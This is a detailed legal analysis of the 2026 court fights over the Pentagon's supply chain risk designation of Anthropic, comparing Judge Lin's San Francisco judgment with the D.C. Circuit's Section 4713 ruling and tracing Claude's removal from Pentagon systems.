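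Dunbar answered that if Anthropic could not make Claude transparent enough for the government to accept the risk, "then you shouldn't purchase it". Katsas replied that AI would be "totally different" in three months. Evidence about the current Claude therefore could not prove that the next version would be safe, but it was equally hard for the Pentagon to show that a model Anthropic had not yet built would be dangerous.

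The judges also asked about less intrusive measures. Dunbar said the Pentagon could have used ordinary purchasing powers to keep Claude out of its systems. Swingle answered that a different memo or statement with the same effect "would have been no less intrusive". Anthropic would have lost a similar amount of Pentagon business either way, but an ordinary cancellation would not have publicly labeled it a national security risk.

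Swingle still said that Anthropic had demanded "an operational veto", although the government had given up its claim that the company could exercise one on a deployed model. When Katsas said that Anthropic's red lines were autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, she replied that they "were not the only red lines identified". According to Anthropic, it had offered to drop all the others.

Katsas wondered what a victory for Anthropic would achieve, since Hegseth could repeat the process properly if the court sent the decision back because of procedural mistakes, and the case might return in six months. Dunbar replied that "the means matter". The government had dropped its claim about deployed models after Anthropic had a chance to answer it, which supported his point. If Hegseth had heard from the company before he signed, he would at least have had to give different reasons.

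An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) described the judges as divided, and Bloomberg Government described Katsas and Rao as skeptical of Anthropic. The three judges split the same way when they voted in September. Two days after the hearing, they ordered further briefs, partly about Anthropic's 17 April request that the Pentagon rescind the designation. Courts generally will not review a decision that the same party has asked the agency to reconsider. Anthropic answered on 4 June that it had not asked for formal reconsideration and that its case was "fit for decision now", according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026).

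## The San Francisco court's final judgment, July and August 2026

On 10 June, while the Washington judges were considering the Section 4713 designation, Anthropic moved for summary judgment in San Francisco, asking Lin to decide the case without a trial. The government filed its own motion two weeks later. Both sides agreed that Lin could rule on the written record.

Lin heard argument on 30 July. James Harlow of the Justice Department had replaced Hamilton, and Mongan again spoke for Anthropic. Within five minutes Lin said she saw no new evidence justifying what the government had done, and that if anything its case had got worse, according to Axios' *Judge says government's case got "worse" in Anthropic fight* (2026).

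### The five questions

Lin had sent the lawyers five questions in advance:

- Does the *Pickering* test for the speech of government employees and contractors still apply when the government does more than end a contract?
- What would be left of the First Amendment if the government could punish a contractor whenever it said it had lost trust in it?
- Had any agencies stopped using Claude, or begun to wind it down, since the March injunction?
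- Had any agencies doing national security work expanded their use of it?
- If Anthropic won, should she send the designation back to the Pentagon for another attempt?

In answers recorded in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), Harlow argued that *Pickering* applied because the government had acted as a customer. Lin asked him about a hypothetical government that canceled the contracts of everyone who had ever criticized the president, on the ground that critics could not be trusted. Harlow said *Pickering* would still apply, and that whether the cancellations violated the First Amendment would depend on the facts. He acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never accepted mere dislike of criticism as a legitimate interest. Lin later cited his reluctance to give a plain answer as a sign of where the government's argument led.

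Lin then asked him to imagine that an administration dropped a drone maker and put up billboards attacking it. He said *Pickering* would cover ending the contract, but that warning other companies not to deal with the drone maker would be closer to regulation. This answer hurt the government's case, because Hegseth's boycott had gone further than a warning.

On trust, Harlow compared Claude with a rifle. A buyer can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, he said, but nobody can do that with a frontier model, and each update might contain an undisclosed guardrail. He agreed that distrust alone was not enough and that the government needed "articulable facts". He cited Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" term, its disclosure of the contract talks, a hostile internal message and an executive's question about a military operation. Toward the end he added the refusals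 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which he had forgotten to mention.

Lin wanted to know what the executive had asked. Harlow said the details were unsuitable for the public record, but he insisted that the executive had questioned whether the use was right, not whether Claude was good at the task. In her final judgment, Lin found nothing in the record that settled what the executive had asked.

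Harlow said the Pentagon would finish removing Claude by 30 September, and that several other agencies had been using it only in trials due to end in August. Mongan said that most agencies were still working with Anthropic, that two had paused contracts, and that he knew of none that had canceled one since the injunction.

Harlow objected to the question about expanded use because it involved confidential information and events after the designation. Lin replied that people's later actions can reveal their earlier intent. Harlow asked for a week to prepare an answer, but Mongan said Anthropic's priority was a quick final judgment.

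Mongan did not formally object to Lin sending the designation back to the Pentagon, but saw no lawful way for the Pentagon to make it again. Harlow argued that Lin should send it back but leave it in force, because the Pentagon would probably fix any defects and reach the same decision. That prediction may well have been right, but it did not suggest that the Pentagon would reconsider with an open mind.

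### The "slim" record and the wish to make an example

Lin ruled on 27 August in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic won four of its five claims, one of them only in part. Lin called the measures "illegal and baseless" in the 59-page order.

The government had compiled a record of more than 1,500 pages, apparently mostly documents from agencies that had dropped Claude. Lin called it "slim" because the government's entire rationale was in the four-page Michael memo, which was written after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. Amodei's January essay took up 88 pages of the record, and his *New York Times* interview another 49. Their inclusion fits Anthropic's claim that officials were thinking about its opinions, though it wasn't improper, since agencies have to include what they considered.

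The government had also stopped defending much of the memo. As in the Washington case, it no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only reason to single it out.

The Pentagon's audit, under way in March, did not help the government's case. Five months later, the government did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. Lin did not say whether the Pentagon had completed it.

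She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government, a word taken from Hegseth's post. The timing also supported that conclusion, because Hegseth announced the punishment before his staff had begun the formal process. Telling the public first would not have helped him prevent sabotage, but he needed publicity to warn other companies.

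The government reasonably questioned why Michael would have kept negotiating after Amodei went public if officials were punishing speech. Lin answered that Michael was working toward a contract while Trump and Hegseth punished the company in public, and that the government would plausibly have "quietly made a deal" afterward.

This explains Michael's "very close" email better than a fear of sabotage does. But it would also fit with the government punishing Anthropic for refusing a contract term, so the free speech claim still depended on what the government would have done if the company had refused quietly.

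### Why the government lost on free speech

In March the government argued that it would have taken none of the measures if Anthropic had signed, and Lin said this was the wrong comparison. The government's summer brief made the right comparison, arguing that the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had refused "without making any public statements".

Lin was not persuaded. She pointed out that the government now described the danger as a secret change to a future model, which Anthropic could make whatever the contract said. She therefore treated the argument as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

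This is a good reason to doubt the government's account, but it is weaker evidence of what officials would have done in February. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that signing would avert the designation, and his lawyers developed their theory months later.

Lin also relied on timing. Nobody had described Anthropic as untrustworthy or as a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the measures came the day after Amodei published his refusal. The date of the measures is weaker evidence than she suggested, because Hegseth had privately set that day as the deadline.

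This is probably the part of her judgment most vulnerable on appeal. On summary judgment, a judge must draw reasonable inferences in the losing side's favor, and motive often has to be inferred. However, the government had the burden of proof on this point and had agreed to let the judge decide the case on written filings. Lin cited no testimony from Hegseth about what he would have done if Anthropic had kept quiet.

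In March, the judge had left open whether the First Amendment protects private contract talks. She now held that Anthropic was speaking when it explained its two limits and the reasons for them, "privately and publicly". She relied partly on a 2018 Supreme Court decision about public employees' unions, which recognized that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. Her holding protects the explanation of a refusal, but she did not say that refusing a term is itself speech.

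Lin also fully addressed *Pickering*, which the government had raised too late in March. She held that it did not apply because the government had used its powers as a sovereign, not just as a customer. It had excluded Anthropic from all federal work, told private companies to shun it and tried to deter others. She added that the government would have lost even under *Pickering*, because measures this broad went far beyond a hypothetical risk of sabotage.

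That reasoning works best for the boycott and the federal ban. The Section 3252 designation, taken alone, looks more like a customer's decision, since it concerned only the Pentagon's own systems. Lin judged the three measures together and wrote that the government had conceded this was the right approach. In Parloff's account, however, Harlow said that the defendants were not a "monolith" and that each had acted under different powers.

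### What changed from March

| Claim | March | August |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech | Anthropic would probably win | Anthropic won |
| Denial of due process | Anthropic would probably win | Anthropic won |
| Hegseth's boycott and the Section 3252 designation | Both probably broke the Administrative Procedure Act | Both broke it |
| Agencies' orders to stop using Claude | Not a separate ground for the injunction | Unlawful at the Pentagon and eight other agencies |
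| Trump's power to order the federal ban | Not decided | Anthropic lost |

On due process, Lin had a precedent that was nine days old. The Pentagon had put Hesai Technology on a public list of "Chinese military companies", and on 18 August the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai first. Unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing. Lin saw no principled reason to treat a Section 3252 designation differently.

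The government argued that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, since its revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction. She also found that the new concern about future models did not justify acting without notice. The Pentagon decides when to install a model, so it had time to hear from Anthropic before installing another.

On the supply chain statute, the government asked for maximum deference to its predictions about risk. Lin replied that even then, officials needed some concrete reason to suspect covert sabotage. The government also argued that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This was one of its better arguments, but Michael had not made it in his memo, and nobody had explained in the record why the existing rules on subcontractors were inadequate.

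The government admitted procedural errors but called them harmless, saying there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". This argument could also be used against the government, because the more certain Hegseth had been, the less his staff's analysis could have mattered. Lin held that better information might have changed Hegseth's mind, or that Congress might have intervened if he had told it what the law required him to.

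She also ruled that the designation was arbitrary and that its stated reasons were a pretext, both of which she had earlier found only probable. The government cited a 2022 Supreme Court decision allowing an official to prefer an outcome before the agency has studied it, but the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day.

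The government's explanation had changed too. On 17 March, Michael testified that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, he discussed only the danger from updates.

Lin saw the government's interest in Mythos as further evidence that it did not consider Anthropic a saboteur. She relied on Anthropic's testimony and news reports, and the government offered no evidence to explain the apparent contradiction. Officials might have distrusted Anthropic and still wanted its unusually capable model, but that would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the risk was intolerable.

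The agencies that had dropped Claude denied imposing an unauthorized sanction and described their decisions as "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected that defense for the Treasury, the State Department, the General Services Administration and five others, most of which had acted within hours of Trump's post. She ruled for Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA on this claim because the record did not show that their actions were final.

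Four bodies avoided liability entirely: the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board, the National Endowment for the Arts and the Executive Office of the President. Anthropic accepted that it had no evidence they had carried out the ban.

Anthropic lost outright only on its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin found that Anthropic had only briefly mentioned a few purchasing statutes and Congress's control of spending. Under Supreme Court precedent, showing that a president exceeded a statute does not by itself show a breach of the Constitution. Her ruling therefore reflects the weakness of Anthropic's argument and does not establish that a president may order every agency to drop a supplier.

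She did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, punished the company for petitioning the government, or taken its property without due process.

### The final relief

Lin issued the relief in a separate order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes. She:

- declared that the measures violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the Administrative Procedure Act;
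- permanently barred the government from implementing, enforcing or giving effect to Trump's and Hegseth's directives;
- canceled the Section 3252 designation and sent the matter back to the Pentagon;
- canceled Hegseth's contractor boycott and the actions agencies had taken to carry out Trump's ban.

The final judgment voided the designation, which Lin had only suspended in March, although the Pentagon could still reconsider the matter. To designate Anthropic again, the Pentagon would need new evidence that sabotage was a real danger, not just better paperwork, because Lin had found that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk.

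The judge added the permanent injunction because canceling Hegseth's measures would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's ban again. The Pentagon could still end its dealings with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier.

The government asked for a seven-day delay, as it had in March. This time Lin refused, because the government had complied with her injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

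The relief did not affect the Section 4713 designation, which was still before the Washington court. The subtitle of *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) refers to it as the designation the ruling "leaves standing".

### The reactions

Anthropic welcomed the judgment and said it remained focused on "working productively with the government", according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The company still wanted government business, and its statement was almost as restrained as the one it made in March.

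The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reported that the government said it would appeal. The Pentagon maintained that private companies should not be able to restrict military operations. Lin had not given them that power, since the Pentagon could refuse any contract with such restrictions.

The America First Policy Institute, which had supported the government in Washington, made a more careful objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, and accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thought she had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology.

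The concern is reasonable, because a military that depends on one supplier cannot quickly escape its terms. The Pentagon expected to need until 30 September, seven months after Hegseth's post, to remove Claude. But this is a reason to have several suppliers, or to settle the terms before relying on one. The designation did little to reduce the uncertainty in the meantime, since Hegseth had allowed the Pentagon to keep using Claude for up to six months.

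## The Washington appeals court rules for the Pentagon, September 2026

On 25 September, four weeks after Lin's final judgment, the Washington appeals court upheld the designation that she had no power to review. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that Hegseth had lawfully excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under Section 4713. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In May Rao had doubted that the court could review a designation at all, but it evidently accepted that it could review the exclusion, since it decided the merits. Anthropic said it disagreed, and in October it asked the full court to rehear the case.

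### From trained restrictions to a national security risk

The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk. Katsas started from Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to do certain things. These restrictions had more than once kept Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also recently disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

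Katsas drew on the Michael memo for his account of the operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael had written that an Anthropic executive's question "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Katsas acknowledged Anthropic's suggestion that the episode was a misunderstanding, but he also mentioned press reports that Anthropic had put in the record. According to these reports, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January.

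Anthropic had argued throughout that it has no "kill switch" and cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". He worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

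Katsas gave a more convincing account of the danger than the Michael memo, which had described a hostile company that might tamper with Claude in wartime. He saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", and his argument did not depend on a secret plot, because the company openly trains its values into its models. A supplier that objects to some lawful uses might one day train that objection into a new version, and the Pentagon might discover it only when Claude refused an order.

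There was little evidence that this had already begun. The two limits existed only in the contract, and the known refusals had not involved Claude Gov. But Section 4713 covers what someone "may" do, so the Pentagon did not have to wait for a failure in combat.

### Whether "manipulate" requires bad intent

The harder question was whether this danger legally counted as a "supply chain risk". Section 4713 covers the risk of sabotage, malicious additions and data extraction, and also the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Nobody had shown that Anthropic was a saboteur or had acted with malice, so the case depended on the words "otherwise manipulate".

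Anthropic argued that Congress was thinking of hostile states and other bad actors, not an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries. Katsas disagreed, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". As CCIA explains in its critique of the ruling, he took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", neither of which involves a motive. On this reading, a company that trains a model to decline certain tasks manipulates its design to deny a function. Sabotage is one way of creating a supply chain risk, but an honest company can create one too.

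The wording partly supports him. Congress wrote "any person" and put "maliciously" before only one of the four verbs. A person could also extract data for profit, without wishing to harm the United States.

Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation but reached the opposite result. She thought "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" limited the vaguer word that followed them, "manipulate", to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Courts often read lists this way. For example, a stadium's ban on "knives, clubs and other instruments" would not cover trumpets, because the other items on the list are weapons.

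She also read the law's legislative history as showing that Congress was concerned about "nefarious actors". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

Henderson thought the evidence clearly favored Anthropic, because the company had told the Pentagon exactly which uses it would not permit. She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

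Her best argument was about the breadth of the majority's definition. She pointed out that under that definition, a contractor able and willing to enforce its restrictions would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The same is true of much ordinary software, because every developer arranges and controls how its program works, and most programs restrict what users can do. A password requirement, for example, keeps out anyone who doesn't have the password. If that is manipulation, the definition doesn't distinguish dangerous suppliers from others.

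The majority's reading still limits the power somewhat, because an agency head must also find that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable. But these are judgments about security, to which Katsas gave "more deference" than courts give to most agency decisions. In practice, the power would be limited mainly by the official's own judgment, rather than by the definition, as Anthropic and Henderson wanted.

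Henderson's reading of the text seems better, because it explains why Congress chose such hostile verbs and leaves the word "risk" with a meaning. But a model that refuses an order in battle can get soldiers killed whether or not its maker was honest, and under her reading the Pentagon could not use Section 4713 to remove it from contractors' products. It would have to use ordinary contract terms, which take longer.

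She also worried that the company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. The threat could therefore affect contract talks even if no official carried it out.

### A clean break and a late notice

Anthropic had proposed a narrower exclusion as a less intrusive measure, but Katsas accepted that Hegseth could prefer "making a clean break" to the delay, cost and uncertainty of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) had noted in March that the notice applied to every Anthropic entity.

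The government's lawyer had given Lin a similar reason in March, but she did not accept it because Hegseth had not relied on it at the time. The reason is sensible, particularly for a department with thousands of suppliers. But excluding a company completely is nearly always simpler than excluding it from some contracts, so if administrative convenience is enough to rule out the alternatives, the requirement to consider them will rarely prevent a complete exclusion.

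The majority held that any mistake in skipping Section 4713's usual notice period was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic a further notice with its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and on 3 June Hegseth had refused to reconsider. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped, because it had already challenged the decision and failed.

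His reasoning is practical, since sending the case back would probably have led to another refusal. But it also makes the notice requirement easy to evade. An official could skip the hearing, listen to the company afterward, refuse, and cite that refusal as proof that the hearing would have been pointless.

The majority rejected the constitutional claim of unfair procedure on similar grounds. It held that the Pentagon needed to move quickly, that it had promptly given Anthropic notice and reasons (the reasons came 15 days after the notice), and that the company then had a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion.

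The wait was not long by government standards, but Anthropic was already losing business. Five weeks earlier, the same court had held in the Hesai case that the Pentagon must normally hear from a company before blacklisting it.

### Why the majority saw no retaliation

Katsas agreed with most of Anthropic's free speech claim. He accepted that the First Amendment protected its advocacy on the safe use of AI, and that the exclusion was serious enough to count as retaliation if the advocacy had caused it. Anthropic lost because the majority found "no causal connection" between the two.

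Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the opinion, which is the most important for other companies that criticize their government customers. Katsas relied mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025 and included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating when Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, and acted only after the talks broke down in late February.

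Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post of 27 February because he thought such rhetoric was seldom a good basis for judging whether an official had acted lawfully. He also read the post as mostly about business, because Hegseth complained about how Anthropic dealt with the Pentagon, demanded access for every lawful purpose and objected to a "veto" over operations. Katsas concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual" and that the Constitution did not oblige the Pentagon to keep a supplier it considered a security risk.

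The timeline is good evidence that Hegseth was not punishing Anthropic for its general opinions about AI. It is weaker evidence that he was not punishing the company for its criticism of the Pentagon, which became public only in early 2026, while the contract talks were failing. At the start of the opinion, Katsas described the protected speech as "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Lin had been more concerned with Anthropic's public statements about its dispute with the Pentagon.

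The passage in Reason also omits the evidence most awkward for the government, the complaint in Michael's memo about Anthropic's hostility in the press. Hegseth's insults might have been bluster, but the memo was the Pentagon's formal explanation for the exclusion.

Henderson did not consider the free speech claim because she had already concluded that Hegseth had no authority under the statute. So two of the three Washington judges endorsed the finding on retaliation, and none dissented from it.

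### Where the two courts really disagree

Hegseth made both designations on the same day, based on the same memo, but the two courts reached different results on almost every point.

| | San Francisco court, Section 3252 | Washington appeals court, Section 4713 | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Covert sabotage or similar subversion | Any manipulation that denies a function, whatever the motive | Wording of the statutes |
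| Evidence | "Slim", with no concrete sign of planned sabotage | "Ample", including refusals and the dispute over an operation | Mostly wording |
| Deference | Officials still need a concrete reason for suspicion | Security assessments deserve "more deference" | Real disagreement |
| Less intrusive measures | Hegseth never properly considered any | He could reasonably choose a clean break | Real disagreement |
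| Motive | Punishing public criticism | Responding to a refused contract term | Real disagreement, but about different sets of measures |
| Process | The Pentagon should have heard from Anthropic first | A hearing afterward was enough | Partly wording, mostly real disagreement |

The two rulings differ partly because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently. The catch-all word is "subvert" in Section 3252 and the broader "manipulate" in Section 4713. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny, but he held that they did not control a case under the broader one. A company can therefore be a supply chain risk under Section 4713 without being one under Section 3252.

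The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record "slim" and the D.C. Circuit found "ample support", mostly because they applied different definitions of a supply chain risk to similar evidence. If a supply chain risk requires sabotage, a refusal by Claude proves very little, because it may only show that Anthropic's training was clumsy. If it includes any restriction that denies a function, the same refusal is direct evidence.

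The statutes do not explain why the courts disagreed about deference. Both had to decide whether the Pentagon's reasons were adequate, and both accepted that it knows more than judges about national security. Lin held that even generous deference requires some concrete reason to suspect the supplier. Katsas was more willing to let Hegseth act on uncertainty about a new technology. Deference may have mattered less than it seems on the central question in Washington, because once the definition covered honest restrictions, much of the concrete evidence came from Anthropic's own description of its training.

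Both statutes have nearly the same requirement to consider less intrusive measures. Lin asked whether Hegseth had actually considered the alternatives, while the majority in Washington asked whether his choice was reasonable. Lin's approach fits the statute better, since it requires an actual determination and an explanation to Congress. The majority's approach gives an official more room to act quickly in a war.

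Section 4713 provides a procedure for urgent exclusions with notice afterward, and Section 3252 does not. But an agency must also satisfy the Constitution, whose requirements were the same in both courts. Lin had found no emergency, whereas the majority in Washington accepted that speed was necessary.

The courts' most serious conflict is over motive. It is hard to believe that Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for its speech when he signed one letter and was concerned only with a contract term when he signed the other. However, the courts were judging different sets of measures. Lin also reviewed the federal ban and the contractor boycott, and their breadth was one of her main reasons for finding retaliation.

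The burden of proof also differed between the courts. In San Francisco much of it had shifted to the government, but under the test Katsas described, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Neither court had direct evidence of what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused the term quietly, so whichever side had to prove it was likely to lose.

Hegseth's private ultimatum of 24 February makes Katsas's explanation at least as plausible as Lin's for the Section 4713 exclusion alone. But the timeline does not adequately explain the memo's complaints about the press. The Washington court did not have to judge the boycott, for which Lin's explanation remains much more convincing.

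### A mapping program with one forbidden use

To see how far the majority's rule could reach, suppose a company sells the Army a mapping program for planning supply truck routes. Its license openly forbids using the maps to choose targets for air strikes, and the Army signs it. Later the Pentagon demands the right to use the program for any lawful purpose, and the company refuses.

In the simplest version, nothing in the program prevents an officer from using it to choose targets. The company could only complain, sue or cancel the license. Katsas's definition does not easily fit this version, because the company did not design the program to deny anything. But Henderson understood the majority opinion to cover any contractor that is "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions. If the program needs new maps every month, the company could enforce the ban by withholding them. A lawyer therefore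 could not safely tell the company that it falls outside Section 4713.

If the program contains a lock that rejects lists of targets, the company has designed its product to deny a function, which fits the majority's definition almost exactly. It makes no difference that the company told the Army about the lock or acted from conscience. Hegseth would still have to find that national security required an exclusion and that no milder measure would be enough. An obvious milder measure is to keep the program for the trucks and buy another for targeting, but after this ruling he could argue that he preferred to end the relationship entirely.

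Henderson's definition would cover neither version. It would cover the company if it hid the lock and told the Army that the program had no restrictions.

The map program in the example is also more predictable than Claude, which might matter in later cases. A tester could find the lock in an afternoon, and the officers would then know when not to rely on the program. No one can list everything a large language model will refuse to do, so Katsas's fear of software "shutting down unexpectedly" makes sense for Claude but not for the maps. A later court could limit the ruling to products as hard to predict as Claude. However, Katsas's definition of "manipulate" does not contain that limit, and civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon can use Section 4713.

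### CCIA's objection and the reply

CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in both courts, criticized the ruling a week after it came out. It argues that Congress wrote the law to protect against malicious foreign espionage, and that the majority has turned it into a potentially coercive tool for government purchasing. It says the ruling weakens companies' freedom to set contract terms, because an agency that dislikes a license restriction can now call it a security risk. CCIA expects this to create uncertainty for commercial technology firms that want to work with the military.

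Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that contractors might become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, even though the judges found that speech had played no part. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, although the designation restricts only their work for the Pentagon.

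The best reply comes from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In August he responded to Lin's judgment by arguing that a company cannot expect the benefits of being built into military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

This answers part of CCIA's complaint. A company can still write whatever license it likes and sell to everyone else, and freedom of contract has never included a right to the Pentagon's business. The argument is particularly strong for software that reaches the military inside other companies' products. The Pentagon may not have agreed to the license or even seen it, and it cannot remove the software by canceling a contract it never signed.

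Thayer's argument does not fully answer Henderson's concern about coercion. It justifies refusing to depend on a supplier with unacceptable terms, but a designation also damages the supplier's reputation, and the threat of one can force other suppliers to accept terms they would otherwise reject. Under the majority's ruling, a company can be designated even if it acts openly and with good intentions, which in effect makes the label milder. A bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier is unlikely to know that, and will probably still read "supply chain risk" as a warning that the product is unsafe.

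## Claude's removal from the Pentagon and the pending appeals, September to December 2026

The Pentagon had almost finished removing Claude before the Washington court upheld the exclusion on 25 September. Two weeks earlier, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the work on Maven, Palantir's targeting system, had moved "months ago" and that he expected the remaining classified work to move by the end of September.

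On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) said the removal came more than a month after Hegseth's deadline and complained that nobody had explained the delay. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, put the delay at about two months and attributed it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

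Both counted from Hegseth's original six-month limit, which ran out at the end of August. But in April the Pentagon's chief information officer, Davies, had moved the deadline to 29 September, so the Pentagon finished on time or only a few days late.

Davies could exempt offices that had no alternative to Claude for a critical mission. If the Pentagon's statement is literally true, no office was still relying on such an exemption by October. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, would also have stopped using Mythos, the Anthropic model it had reportedly begun using in April.

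### What replaced Claude

OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok replaced Claude on Maven. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He gave no figures, and he had led the dispute with Anthropic. The comparison may also have been uneven, because the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of Claude while it was removing the old ones. Google expanded its work with the Pentagon in the same period, according to 정.

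Michael made a better argument about dependence. He said that, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, since any developer can fall behind its rivals. This is a sensible reason to add suppliers, even without any finding about sabotage, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not be one of them.

The Pentagon may have found it easier to change models than to make them useful. One official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed the platform, which could not read an email inbox, let the official build agents, or give other software access to the models. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that Claude is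 better than its replacements.

### Civilian agencies get a new price

Relations with the rest of the government were improving. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", but Michael responded that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Curi (2026) wrote in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

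Civilian agencies can buy Claude through OneGov, a program in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices for the whole government. GSA had terminated Anthropic's OneGov agreement after Trump's ban, according to *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, early advice to contractors from the law firm Taft. Taft listed the Department of Health and Human Services, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the national laboratories among the organizations that had tried or adopted Claude under the agreement. After Lin's March injunction, GSA restored Anthropic to its earlier position.

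By September, agencies could again get Claude for $1 per user, and Anthropic extended the offer to 31 October, as Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. Just before the offer expired, GSA and Anthropic expanded the agreement. Agencies now get a 40% discount on use billed by the token, with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Tokens are the word fragments AI companies use to measure how much a customer uses a model.

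An agency risked almost nothing by signing up at $1 per user. Under the new terms, its bill grows with its use, so spending will be a better guide to how much agencies want Claude. The agreement is weak evidence of demand because no agency has to buy anything.

Still, the General Services Administration expanded the deal a month after the Washington court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion. Lin's judgment stopped agencies from enforcing Trump's ban but did not require them to negotiate a discount. The government's positions are consistent if its worry is that Claude might refuse an order in combat, since that risk matters much less in an office that uses Claude to summarize documents. They are much harder to reconcile with the Michael memo's description of Anthropic as a "hostile party".

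### What contractors should do

Military contractors have to follow both courts' rulings. Lin's August judgment allows the Pentagon to drop Claude but not to forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this distinction as central to the decision. The Washington ruling requires contractors to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. The two rules are compatible in principle, but many companies use the same staff and software for their Pentagon work and their other business.

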